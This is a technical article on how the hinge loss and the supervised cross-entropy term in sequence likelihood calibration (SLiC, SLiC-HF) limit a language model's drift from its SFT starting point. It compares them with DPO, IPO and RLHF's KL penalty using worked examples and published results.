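# How the hinge loss and the supervised term limit drift in sequence likelihood calibration

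## Sequence likelihood calibration and the problem of drift

Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) trains a language model on pairs of outputs, one better and one worse. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2022 for tasks such as summarisation and adapted it to human preferences in 2023. Such training starts from a model that already writes fluently and tends to change it in more ways than the pairs specify. This movement away from the starting model is called drift. Some methods subtract an explicit penalty for drift from the training objective. SLiC in its usual form has no such penalty, but it has a loss that goes flat once the better output leads by a set margin, and a second term that keeps training the model on chosen texts.

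### From next-token prediction to preference training

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole output y for an input x, written P(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Such products are tiny, so practitioners take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

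log P(y|x) = Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

An output of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a log-probability of about −69. The difference between two log-probabilities is the natural log of the ratio of the probabilities, so a difference of 1 means one output is about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

After pretraining a language model on a large body of text, developers usually collect inputs paired with good outputs and train the model to make those outputs more probable. This step is called supervised fine-tuning, and it produces the SFT model. The loss for an input x and output y is the cross-entropy, −log P(y|x), and minimising it is maximum-likelihood training.

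Good outputs take a lot of work to write, whereas people can compare two existing ones fairly easily. A preference pair consists of an input x, a preferred output y+ and a dispreferred output y−. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard pipeline, in which the SFT model generates both outputs and human labellers choose between them. Developers then fit a reward model, a network r(x, y) that gives each output a single number. They normally assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers y+ to y− is σ(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward for a given input does not change it.

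Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) next trains the language model to earn high reward. Its objective, to be maximised, is

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(P ‖ P_ref)

with the average E taken over outputs that the model in training itself generates. P_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. The objective has a known exact solution:

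P*(y|x) = P_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the solution as tilting the reference model toward high-reward responses, with a large β making the tilt gentle. Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because it sums over every possible output. Developers therefore approach the optimum by sampling responses, scoring them and updating the model, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

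### Two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric, and the difference matters whenever someone claims that a loss keeps a model "close" to its start. The RLHF penalty is the reverse KL, an average over the trained model's own samples:

reverse KL(P ‖ P_ref) = E over y from P of [log P(y|x) − log P_ref(y|x)]

The forward KL swaps the two models and averages over samples from the SFT model:

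forward KL(P_ref ‖ P) = E over y from P_ref of [log P_ref(y|x) − log P(y|x)]

If the SFT model splits its probability evenly between two outputs and training removes one of them completely, the reverse KL is only log 2, about 0.69. The forward KL is infinite, because the SFT model still produces an output that the trained model never would. The reverse KL is large when the trained model starts to produce text that the SFT model would almost never have written. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the reverse form, computed on generated samples, as the regulariser in most RLHF implementations as of 2026.

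### Why drift matters

A reward model learns from a limited set of outputs, most of them similar to what the SFT model writes, and its scores are unreliable for outputs unlike these. Rafailov and colleagues give this as one reason for the KL term, and preserving variety in the model's outputs as another. Without enough restraint, a model can drift toward text that the reward model scores highly but that *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes as low-quality or unnatural.

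Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judgement (the "gold" model), used it to label 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised language models against the proxies and watched the gold score. It rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. That is overoptimisation: a fall in true quality while the training objective keeps improving. With d as the square root of the reverse KL from the initial model, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

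R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where a and b are fitted constants that depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and every further step away from the start lowers true quality.

Two of their findings complicate the use of KL as a measure of safety. First, a KL penalty in their experiments did not improve the gold score attainable at a given KL distance. It acted like stopping the run early, although they warn that this result may depend on hyperparameters. Second, KL grew at very different rates under different optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning produced far more of it than best-of-n sampling, in which the model generates n outputs and the reward model picks one. A well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL, and some changes that add a lot of KL are irrelevant to reward. Two losses that leave a model at the same KL from its start have therefore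 not necessarily done equal good or equal harm.

Models trained without a separate reward model also eventually lose quality as they drift. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements to measure the quality of models trained directly on preference pairs, and found that the same formula fitted win rate as a function of KL, with half the error of a quadratic curve. SLiC can also train directly on pairs, which is the reason to ask about its drift.

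### The origin of SLiC

SLiC was originally developed to improve how models rank their own outputs, not to limit drift. Most datasets for text generation have one target per input, so maximum-likelihood training raises the probability of that target but does not directly train the model to rank the many other acceptable or unacceptable outputs. The resulting models can write good text but still be poor at identifying which of their own outputs is best.

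Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) put a number on this in *BRIO*, a paper on summarisation. They took BART, a pretrained model, generated several summaries of each news article, and picked out the best and the worst by ROUGE, a score for word overlap with a human-written reference summary. BART gave the better summary the higher probability 54.80% of the time, little better than a coin. Their remedy was a ranking loss over the whole list of candidates, sorted from best to worst:

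Σ over i < j of max(0, (j − i)δ − f(yᵢ) + f(yⱼ))

The function f is the log-probability divided by a power of the output's length, and the required lead, (j − i)δ, grows with the gap in rank. A pair that already has its required lead adds nothing to the loss. After training with both this loss and a cross-entropy loss, the figure rose from 54.80% to 79.63%.

The cross-entropy loss matters for drift because it keeps the model able to generate text. Liu and colleagues report that a model fine-tuned on the ranking loss alone could no longer do so, though it could still score candidates from another model. A small weight on the cross-entropy loss was apparently enough to prevent this. On a news dataset, their best ROUGE came when the ranking loss had 100 times the weight of the cross-entropy loss, and the score fell at 1,000 times.

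Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022) built on this in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, the paper that named SLiC. They saw bad ranking behind several familiar nuisances: output quality that fell when the decoder searched through more candidates, and the need for ad hoc corrections for length and repetition. Their procedure adds a third stage after pretraining and fine-tuning:

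1. The SFT model generates a set of candidates for each input in its own training data.
2. A similarity score compares each candidate with the reference text. The score uses the model's internal representations of spans of 1, 2, 4 and 8 tokens, so the training signal is not the ROUGE metric that later judges the results.
3. Training continues on the SFT model with a loss that pushes the more similar candidate's log-probability above the less similar one's.

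They tried four losses for the third step, including BRIO's list-wise loss. The simplest gave the largest gain. It was a hinge loss on a random pair of candidates, with one fixed margin and no correction for length. They added a regularisation term to this loss, testing both cross-entropy on the reference text and a token-level KL penalty toward the SFT model.

### The step to human preferences

Nothing in the hinge depends on where the ranking comes from. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, replaced similarity to a reference with human preference and applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, where raters judged a 770-million-parameter model at least as good as a 6-billion-parameter model trained with PPO. The loss for one example is

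max(0, δ − log P(y+|x) + log P(y−|x)) − λ log P(y_ref|x)

and its symbols are as follows.

- x is the input, in this case a Reddit post.
- y+ and y− are the preferred and dispreferred outputs.
- P is the model in training. It starts as the SFT model.
- δ is the margin, the lead in log-probability at which the hinge reaches zero. The SLiC-HF experiments set it to 1.0.
- y_ref is the target output, the text on which the supervised term trains.
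- λ is the weight of that supervised term.

The raw margin is m = log P(y+|x) − log P(y−|x), so the first term is max(0, δ − m).

The pairs can come from two places. In the "direct" variant, they are the human-labelled pairs, even if other models wrote the summaries. In the "sample and rank" variant, the SFT model generates eight summaries per post, and a separate model trained on human preferences ranks them in a knockout tournament. The direct variant takes less compute, but it trains on text that the SFT model might rarely produce.

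The target output also varies. Zhao and colleagues used either the human-written reference summary or the best-ranked sample. *3D-Properties* (2024), a study of DPO's weaknesses, writes the SLiC loss with the preferred output y+ as the target, so the same text appears in both terms. Despite the shared subscript, y_ref is a piece of text and is unrelated to the reference model P_ref. The SLiC-HF loss contains no reference model; the 2023 paper offers the supervised term as a substitute for the KL penalty that needs fewer computing resources.

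### DPO and IPO in the same notation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in the same year, starts from the exact solution of the RLHF objective. Solving that equation for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(P*(y|x)/P_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Substituted into the Bradley–Terry model, the unknown Z(x) cancels, because both outputs share the same input. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

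log(1 + exp(−βρ))

The normalised margin ρ is the raw margin under the model in training minus the raw margin under the reference model. It is zero at the start of training, whatever the pair's raw margin under the SFT model.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) came out of a criticism of DPO. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, observed that if the data show one output always winning, Bradley–Terry can fit them only with an infinite difference in reward, and the optimal model then gives the loser zero probability however large β is. Their alternative asks for a finite normalised margin, 1/(2τ), where τ is the weight on the KL term in their objective. With β = 2τ, and leaving aside a constant factor, the loss is

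(βρ − 1)²

which is smallest at ρ = 1/β and rises on either side. Conventions differ here. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes the same loss with 1/2 in place of 1, so a reported β of 0.1 can mean a target of 10 or of 5.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) showed in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that DPO, IPO and SLiC belong to one family of losses, each built from a convex function of a margin. With u as the scaled margin, and again without constant factors:

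| Method | Scaled margin u | Preference loss | Added term | Reference model in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF | m/δ | max(0, 1 − u) | −λ log P(y_ref) | no |
| DPO | βρ | log(1 + exp(−u)) | none | yes |
| IPO | βρ | (u − 1)² | none | yes |

### What could hold the model in place

None of the three losses contains the RLHF penalty, which is an average over the current model's own samples. For DPO, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as "implicitly integrated" through the reference model. That is true of the derivation, but the constraint's effect in training is less clear, because the reference model enters only through ρ. If the log-probabilities of y+ and y− both fall by 50, neither ρ nor the loss changes. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) raises this objection to both DPO and IPO,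 arguing that they control the ratio between the two outputs but not the probability of each one.

SLiC-HF looks even more exposed to drift, because its only record of the starting model is the weights from which training begins. But its hinge loss becomes completely flat once the margin is reached, and its supervised term acts on the probability of an actual text, which a ratio cannot do. Which of these features, if any, keeps a trained model near its start?

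## The hinge term: where the push stops and what it leaves free

The hinge can restrain a model only because its loss goes flat past a certain point. Its effect on drift therefore depends on where that point lies for each pair and on what can still change once the pair is past it.

### The gradient for one pair

For a pair whose raw margin m is below δ, the hinge loss equals δ − m. Its gradient with respect to the model's parameters is

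∇(δ − m) = −∇log P(y+|x) + ∇log P(y−|x)

Training steps go against the gradient, so the pair pushes the log-probability of y+ up and that of y− down, each with weight 1. The weight is the same whether the pair is 20 nats short of its margin or 0.01 nats short, where a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm. Once the difference in log-probability exceeds δ, the loss and its gradient are both zero, and the pair is saturated.

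A small enough step on a single unsaturated pair always raises m, but it may not raise log P(y+|x). The same network computes both probabilities, and the two outputs often share much of their wording, so lowering the probability of y− can also lower that of y+. Researchers call this likelihood displacement.

### Training as pairs saturate

Zhao and colleagues trained SLiC-HF in batches of 32. The hinge gradient for a batch is the average over its pairs, and saturated pairs, which have met their margin, contribute zero. If 24 of the 32 pairs are saturated, only the other eight determine the gradient's direction, and its size is a quarter of what it would be if all 32 pairs had the same average gradient as those eight.

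The update steps may shrink less than the gradient, because common optimisers such as Adam and Adafactor divide each gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. When gradients get smaller over many batches, the divisor shrinks too, so the few pairs still below their margin can change the weights almost as much per step as the whole set did at the start. A low hinge loss is therefore weak evidence that a model has nearly stopped changing.

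A saturated pair does not always stay saturated either. All pairs depend on the same parameters, so a step for pair j also changes the margin of pair i. With learning rate η and a small step on pair j alone, the change is approximately

Δmᵢ ≈ η ∇mᵢ · ∇mⱼ

If the dot product is negative, pair i's lead shrinks. If δ is 1 and the lead is 1.2, a step that reduces the lead by 0.3 nats leaves it at 0.9, which is below δ, so the hinge starts to push on the pair again.

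The "sample and rank" variant of SLiC-HF creates such conflicts in its data. With four candidates, the ranking model compares c1 with c2 and c3 with c4, then compares the two winners. If c1 and c3 win their first comparisons and c1 wins the final, c3 is the preferred output in one pair and the dispreferred output in another. Even after c3 leads c4 by the required δ, the pair from the final keeps pushing c3 down, which can cut that lead below δ again. All the terms can reach zero together only if c1 leads c3 by at least δ and c3 leads c4 by at least δ, which puts c1 at least 2δ above c4.

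Where the dot product is positive, steps on other pairs move a saturated pair further past δ. The hinge penalizes m only below δ, so it does not pull the pair back, whereas IPO's squared loss would.

### The normalised hinge

Two different losses are called SLiC. One, the SLiC-HF hinge, acts on the raw margin. The other comes from *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which several SLiC researchers co-wrote. The paper is mostly about sampling better training pairs, with a method called RSO, but it also reworks the SLiC loss to fit the theory behind DPO.

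The derivation starts from the same formula as DPO's, in which y+ beats y− with probability σ(βρ). Learning from preferences then becomes binary classification. The classifier's score for a pair is βρ, with a fixed slope β and no bias term, and a positive score predicts that y+ wins. Logistic regression on this score is DPO. Swapping the logistic loss for a hinge gives the loss that Liu and colleagues call "hinge-norm":

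max(0, 1 − βρ)

(They write the scale as γ and use β for the temperature of their sampling procedure.) The push stops at ρ = 1/β, so 1/β has the same role as δ in SLiC-HF.

The SLiC-HF hinge has the same form with m in place of ρ, once a constant factor is taken out:

max(0, δ − m) = δ · max(0, 1 − m/δ)

The constant matters only when a supervised term is added to the hinge loss, because dividing the hinge by δ weakens it relative to that term. At δ = 20 and the same λ, the supervised term has 20 times as much relative weight in the scaled form as in the SLiC-HF form.

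A raw hinge is equivalent to a normalised hinge whose reference model gives every output the same probability, because that reference's raw margin is always zero and ρ equals m. The chip company Cerebras describes the reference-free switch in its preference-loss code this way, saying that the loss implicitly assumes a reference that assigns equal probability to all responses. No trained language model comes close to doing this, so for real models the raw and normalised hinges stop in different places.

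### The support-vector-machine analogy

Liu and colleagues describe DPO as logistic regression on preference data and SLiC as "almost" equivalent to a support vector machine (SVM). An SVM is a classifier that separates two classes of points with the widest possible gap. In its standard form it minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − s)

where w is the classifier's weight vector, C is a constant, and s is the score of a training point, positive when the point is on the correct side. Only the points at the edge of the gap or on the wrong side of that edge affect the solution. These are the support vectors. Anyone who deletes one of the other points and refits the classifier gets the same boundary.

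A saturated pair resembles one of those other points in that it adds nothing to the current gradient. But a pair that saturated halfway through training had already changed the model by then, so deleting it from the start would generally lead to a different model.

The larger difference is that neither hinge loss for language models has a counterpart to the first term of the SVM objective, ½‖w‖². Without that term, any w that separates the classes reaches zero loss when scaled up enough, so the loss does not favor the boundary with the largest margin. Tang and colleagues, who also draw the comparison with SVMs, write that on separable data the hinge finds the largest-margin boundary, whereas the logistic loss keeps pushing scores up without limit. Their statement about the hinge holds for an SVM with its weight penalty. With the hinge alone, training stops at the first zero-loss model it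 reaches, which depends partly on the SFT weights, the learning rate and the order of the data.

The word "almost" in the RSO paper refers to the supervised term in the original SLiC loss and its tournament ranking. The missing weight penalty matters more for drift, because it is the part of an SVM that keeps the weights small.

### Where the two versions stop

With SLiC-HF's δ of 1, the hinge goes flat once y+ is about 2.7 times as probable as y−. The RSO experiments used a default scale of 0.05, which puts the threshold at 20 nats, so the ratio has to grow by a factor of about 485 million before the hinge goes flat. The change is less extreme per token. If both outputs have 50 tokens, it is enough to multiply the probability of each token in y+ by 1.22 and divide that of each token in y− by 1.22. Liu and colleagues also tried scales of 0.005 and 0.5 (thresholds of 200 and 2 nats) and got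 the best win rate at 0.05.

Comparing the thresholds requires knowing which margin each applies to. For three pairs with raw margins of +20, 0 and −20 nats under the SFT model, the table shows the raw margin at which each loss stops pushing, with the required change in brackets.

| Raw margin under the SFT model | Raw hinge, δ = 1 | Raw hinge, δ = 20 | Normalised hinge, 1/β = 1 | Normalised hinge, 1/β = 20 |
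|---|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | already past it (0) | 20 (0) | 21 (+1) | 40 (+20) |
| 0 | 1 (+1) | 20 (+20) | 1 (+1) | 20 (+20) |
| −20 | 1 (+21) | 20 (+40) | −19 (+1) | 0 (+20) |

The two versions agree only on the middle pair. On the first pair, the SLiC-HF hinge is inactive from the start, and the log-probability margin could shrink by 19 nats before the hinge became active. The normalised hinge pushes on that pair from the first step, although the SFT model already ranks it correctly by a wide margin. On the last pair, the SLiC-HF hinge keeps pushing until the order has reversed. The normalised hinge with a threshold of 20 stops when y+ and y− are equally probable, and with a threshold of 1 it stops while y− is still about 180 million times as probable as y+.

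The raw hinge thus concentrates on pairs that the SFT model ranks wrongly or by too small a margin. If an SFT model orders its outputs about as well as BART did in the BRIO test (54.80% correct), up to roughly half of the pairs could be saturated before training begins. Some of the remaining pairs are mislabelled. The ranking model behind SLiC-HF agreed with human judgements on 73.23% of held-out pairs, so the SFT model sometimes ranked a pair at −20 correctly. The raw hinge still pushes such a pair by 21 nats to reverse its order, whereas the normalised hinge stops after a fixed change of 1/β, however the SFT model ranked the pair.

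Cho's blog post *Continued musing on DPO* examines a related hinge loss with no constant. It requires the raw margin to reach k times the reference model's raw margin, where k is the ratio of two coefficients in his notation. At k = 1, a model that starts as a copy of the reference has zero loss on every pair and learns almost nothing. The constant 1 in hinge-norm prevents this. At k = 0, the reference drops out of the loss and the model learns from every pair it ranks wrongly, but Cho points out that nothing in the loss limits how far the model can move from the reference.

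Cho also argues that DPO learns mainly from pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly. That follows from his loss when k is large, but DPO and hinge-norm both fix k at 1, and both give every pair the same weight at the start of training. Even with k at 1, though, a loss defined relative to a reference can be fully satisfied while the model still prefers the wrong output, as Cho more modestly observes.

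### What papers and libraries mean by SLiC

Tang and colleagues list SLiC as max(0, 1 − βρ), the normalised version, and leave out the supervised term. In *RainbowPO*, a comparison of DPO variants, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) classify SLiC-HF as a hinge loss that uses the SFT model as reference, plus a supervised term. That combination matches neither the original loss nor the hinge-norm loss tested in the RSO paper.

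The RSO paper tests a raw hinge alongside hinge-norm and calls it SLiC. It drops the supervised term, reporting that the term did not significantly improve the final metrics. It also applies its default scale of 0.05 to the raw margin, which makes δ equal to 20, whereas SLiC-HF used 1. For the pair that starts at −20, this raises the required change from 21 nats to 40. A published result for "SLiC" can therefore concern a loss that stops pushing at a different margin and has no supervised term.

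Most software now uses the normalised version. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page documents the preference losses in TRL, a widely used open-source training library (stable release 1.10.0). TRL's "hinge" option is the RSO paper's hinge on normalised likelihoods, with beta defined as the reciprocal of the margin. The default beta is 0.1, so the push stops at a normalised margin of 10 nats. The page describes a higher beta as allowing less deviation from the reference model, which for the hinge only means that the push stops at a smaller margin.

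Users can add an "sft" loss with a weight they choose, but combining it with "hinge" does not reproduce SLiC-HF. The margin is still normalised, and the supervised loss uses the preferred response, whereas SLiC-HF used a human-written summary or the best-ranked sample.

PyTorch's fine-tuning library, torchtune, based its code on TRL's and named the loss RSOLoss, although the loss doesn't include the sampling procedure RSO is named after. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* for CPO uses the same description of "hinge", including the reference to normalised likelihood. But CPO has no reference model to normalise by, so its hinge can only act on the raw margin. CPO also adds a supervised loss, so its hinge option is closer to SLiC-HF than the DPO trainer's is.

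TRL's logs make saturation fairly easy to follow. The logged reward margin is βρ averaged over pairs, and the hinge is flat for any pair whose βρ exceeds 1, whatever beta is. The average can pass 1 while many pairs are still below that threshold, because pairs far above it pull the average up. TRL also logs the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected outputs separately, which can show movement that the hinge loss does not.

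### What saturation does not bound

Like the DPO and IPO losses, both hinge losses stay the same when the two log-probabilities shift by the same amount. They also stay the same however far the margin exceeds the threshold, which is not true of DPO or IPO. They also do not depend on how the model divides probability among outputs that appear in no pair.

An invented example shows how much room this leaves. Suppose a reference model can produce only four outputs for some input: y+, y−, and two that never appear in the training pairs. The reference model gives y+ and y− equal probability, so the raw and normalised margins are the same, and the threshold is 1.

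| Model | y+ | y− | Third output | Fourth output | Margin | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy A | 0.439 | 0.161 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.07 |
| Policy B | 0.0272 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.9528 | 1 | 2.01 |

Policies A and B both have zero hinge loss. Policy A moves some probability from y− to y+ and leaves the rest alone. Policy B makes y+ eleven times less likely than before and produces the fourth output, about which the data contain no information, 95% of the time. The forward KL differs just as sharply between the two, at 0.07 nats for A and 2.54 nats for B.

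With only four outputs, the reverse KL is limited. If policy B gave the fourth output nearly all the probability, its reverse KL would approach log 10, about 2.30 nats. Language models have far more possible outputs, most of them extremely improbable, so their reverse KL can be much larger. If a model put all its probability on a single 100-token text, and each token had probability one half under the reference, the reverse KL would be about 69 nats. The hinge loss on other outputs could still be zero.

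Tang and colleagues argue that losses that stop or reverse their push at high ρ do not allow individual responses to deviate from the reference. This is reasonable as a claim about ρ, at least for the pair's own push, but too strong as a claim about individual responses. Under policy B, ρ is exactly 1 even though y+ has lost nine-tenths of its probability.

Training will not necessarily reach policy B just because the loss permits it. Suppose the model had one freely adjustable score per output and turned the scores into probabilities with a softmax (exponentiate, then divide by the sum). The gradient of the margin would then raise the score of y+, lower that of y− by the same amount, and leave the other two scores unchanged. Small gradient steps would end at probabilities of about 0.459, 0.169, 0.279 and 0.093, with a reverse KL of 0.07 nats, very close to policy A. Training can get near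 policy B only if updates meant for y+ and y− also change the scores of other outputs. In a neural network they do, because all outputs share parameters, and the hinge loss has no term that measures how much those scores change.

Zhao and colleagues report that in the "direct" variant of SLiC-HF, the hinge loss fell as expected during training, but the summaries kept getting longer and never settled at a stable length. The SFT model averaged 23.57 words per summary, while the direct model averaged 41.03, even at a checkpoint chosen for quality using the ranking model. The "sample and rank" variant converged at around 38 words. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the direct variant did not converge because the human-labelled pairs were too unlike the SFT model's own text.

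The raw margin may have contributed too. Each extra token lowers an output's log-probability, so a preferred output that is longer than its rival usually starts with a deficit, and the raw hinge stays active longest on those pairs. Length is only an indirect sign of drift, and some of the increase may reflect what raters like. But the summaries grew longer even though this run included the supervised term, whose targets were human-written summaries of about 27 words.

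## The supervised term as a substitute for a KL penalty

In SLiC-HF, Zhao and colleagues use the supervised term, −λ log P(y_ref|x), in place of RLHF's KL penalty. For one choice of target output, this term provably serves the same purpose, although it penalizes the forward KL rather than RLHF's reverse KL. In practice, SLiC uses other targets, and with those the model that minimizes the supervised loss differs from the SFT model.

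### When cross-entropy acts as a KL penalty

Suppose the target outputs are fresh samples from the SFT model, P_ref. Adding and subtracting log P_ref(y|x) splits the average supervised loss into two parts:

E[−log P(y|x)] = E[−log P_ref(y|x)] + E[log P_ref(y|x) − log P(y|x)]

All three averages are over y from P_ref. The first part on the right is the entropy of the SFT model's outputs, which is constant because training does not change P_ref. The second is the forward KL(P_ref ‖ P). A supervised term with weight λ therefore has the same average gradient as a forward KL penalty with weight λ. Since P_ref appears only in the constant, developers can discard the SFT weights once they have generated the samples.

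The same algebra applies when the targets come from any distribution Q. *MixCE* (Zhang, Wu et al., 2023) describes maximum-likelihood training as minimising the cross-entropy of the model relative to the data distribution. With targets from Q, the loss is a constant plus KL(Q ‖ P), which is smallest when the model P matches Q. Minimising this loss therefore keeps the model at its SFT starting point only if Q is the SFT model's distribution.

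The four-output example from the discussion of the hinge shows what the supervised term adds. Policies A and B both had zero hinge loss, even though B had moved 95% of its probability to an output that appeared in no pair.

| Model | Hinge loss | Cross-entropy on SFT samples | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1 | 1.31 | 0 |
| Policy A | 0 | 1.39 | 0.07 |
| Policy B | 0 | 3.85 | 2.54 |

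With λ = 1, the combined loss is about 2.5 nats higher for B than for A. Policy A has the lowest combined loss of any possible model for any λ from just above zero to about 7.2. Of all the models that give y+ a lead of 1 over y−, A has the smallest forward KL. It leaves the probabilities of the other two outputs unchanged and divides the remaining 0.60 in the ratio e to 1, which gives y+ 0.439 and y− 0.161. Above 7.2, the supervised term outweighs the hinge, and the best model's lead is smaller than the margin. At λ = 20, it gives y+ 0.35 and y− 0.25, a lead of 0.34.

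With the right targets, the supervised term can replace a KL penalty in this small case, because the hinge loss sets how far the pair must move and the supervised term keeps everything else from changing.

### Human references, best-ranked samples and preferred outputs

When the target outputs are the human-written summaries from the fine-tuning data, Q is the distribution of human writing. The SFT model learned from these same summaries, so it may already be near Q, in which case the term does roughly what Zhao and colleagues intend. But the dataset has only one summary for each of its 117,000 training posts, and the supervised loss on a post keeps falling until the model assigns that summary a probability of 1. Zhao and colleagues avoided such memorisation during fine-tuning by keeping the checkpoint with the lowest perplexity (the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token) on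 held-out posts. SLiC-HF then resumes training on the same summaries from that checkpoint. The supervised term therefore pushes the model towards memorising them, though probably slowly, because the learning rate is a hundred times lower (10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻³).

Selecting the best-ranked of several SFT samples shifts the distribution of the targets away from the SFT model's. If the ranker orders all outputs consistently and the SFT model draws n samples at its own probabilities, the distribution of the best-ranked sample has a reverse KL from the SFT model of log n − (n − 1)/n. For the eight samples in SLiC-HF, that is about 1.2 nats. The forward KL is about 4.9 nats, because the SFT model often writes poor outputs that are almost never ranked best. A model that fitted these targets perfectly would drift by these amounts even without the hinge loss.

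The sampling settings shift the targets further. Zhao and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens likelier, and allowed only the 40 most probable tokens at each step. Cross-entropy on these samples favours a model whose outputs vary less than the SFT model's, even if the ranker picks among the samples at random.

Preferred outputs from human-labelled pairs can lie even further away, since other models wrote them. They also change how the two terms interact. While a pair is below its margin, the loss pushes log P(y+|x) up with weight 1 + λ. Once the pair reaches its margin, only the supervised term's weight λ remains, and that term usually keeps widening the gap between the preferred and rejected outputs after the hinge has stopped.

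Which policy the supervised term favours depends on its targets, as a third policy in the four-output example shows. Policy C gives y+ a probability of 0.97 and each other output 0.01. Its forward KL is 1.92 nats, compared with 0.07 for policy A, so a supervised term on SFT samples strongly favours A. If y+ is the only target, the cross-entropy is 0.82 for A and 0.03 for C, so the term favours C.

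### After the hinge goes flat

Unlike the hinge loss, the supervised term never saturates, because its gradient on a single text vanishes only at a probability of 1, which a language model does not reach on text of any substantial length. Once most pairs have met their margin, the supervised term supplies most of the gradient, so the choice of target determines how further training changes the model.

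If the targets are SFT samples, the supervised term moves the model back toward its starting point. Some pairs then drop below the margin, the hinge loss becomes active on them again, and training settles where the two terms balance. If the only target is y+, the model moves past policy A toward policy C and beyond for any λ above zero. A small λ only delays this, and an optimiser that rescales gradients, such as Adafactor, can remove much of the delay.

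The SLiC-HF paper directly tests how far such targets move a model by themselves. As baselines, Zhao and colleagues continued ordinary fine-tuning on selected texts, without the hinge loss. They scored each model by its ranker win rate, the percentage of posts for which an 11-billion-parameter ranking model ranks the model's summary above the human-written one.

| Targets for further fine-tuning | Average words | Ranker win rate |
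|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 23.57 | 44.96% |
| Preferred outputs from human-labelled pairs | 31.22 | 51.65% |
| Best of eight SFT samples, chosen by the ranking model | 28.26 | 65.43% |

Training with cross-entropy on preferred outputs lengthened the summaries by almost eight words, and training with it on the best samples lengthened them by almost five. Both runs improved the win rate, though the 65.43% for the best samples is inflated because the same ranking model chose the targets and judged the results. Since this loss changes the model so much, it is not purely a restraint. SLiC-HF weights it by λ and combines it with the hinge loss, so its effect there may be much smaller.

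### The difference from RLHF's penalty

The reverse KL in RLHF rises as soon as strange text appears in the model's own samples. The supervised term is computed only on a fixed set of texts, so new text affects it indirectly. Because probabilities sum to one, any probability the model gives to new text must come from other text.

That indirect effect can be very weak. Suppose a trained model behaves exactly like the SFT model 90% of the time and otherwise produces one particular 100-token text, and that the SFT model gives each token of that text a probability of one half. The forward KL is −log 0.9, or about 0.11 nats, while the reverse KL is about 6.6 nats, roughly 60 times as large. Even a supervised term with ideal targets would barely penalize this fault, although a user would notice it within a few dozen outputs.

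The reverse KL takes more computation than the supervised term because the trainer has to generate text during training and score it under a stored copy of the SFT model. In the PPO system that Zhao and colleagues use for comparison, training holds four networks of equal size in memory: the model itself, a value network that predicts future reward, the reward model and the SFT copy. SLiC-HF holds only the model itself, which cuts the memory for weights to a quarter. But of the three networks it removes, only the SFT copy is needed for the KL penalty. Generation may be where SLiC-HF is more convenient, because it can produce all its samples in parallel before training begins, whereas PPO has to wait for each update before it can generate the next batch.

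### The 2022 comparison of regularisers

In the original SLiC paper, Zhao and colleagues tested the hinge loss with no regulariser, with cross-entropy on the reference text, and with a KL term. They used a model with about 500 million parameters and four summarisation datasets: two of news articles, one of chat dialogues, and one of personal stories from Reddit (RedditTIFU). They scored each model by the geometric mean of three ROUGE measures, averaged over the datasets.

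The KL term in this test differs from RLHF's penalty. At each position in the human-written target, it compares the trained model's next-token distribution with the SFT model's. (The printed formula includes only the target token's probability. Zhao and colleagues presumably meant a sum over the vocabulary, since the formula taken literally is smallest when that probability has fallen to about 37% of its SFT value.) The trained model comes first in the divergence, as in RLHF's reverse KL, which is also a sum of next-token terms when taken over a whole output. But in RLHF the model samples the preceding words itself, whereas here they come from the human text, so the term does not measure how the model continues text it wrote itself.

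The table gives the improvement over the SFT model. The last column repeats the calculation from the printed scores without RedditTIFU.

| Regulariser | Average gain, four datasets | Average gain without RedditTIFU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.48% | 2.42% |
| Cross-entropy | 4.06% | 3.27% |
| Token-level KL | 4.09% | 3.12% |

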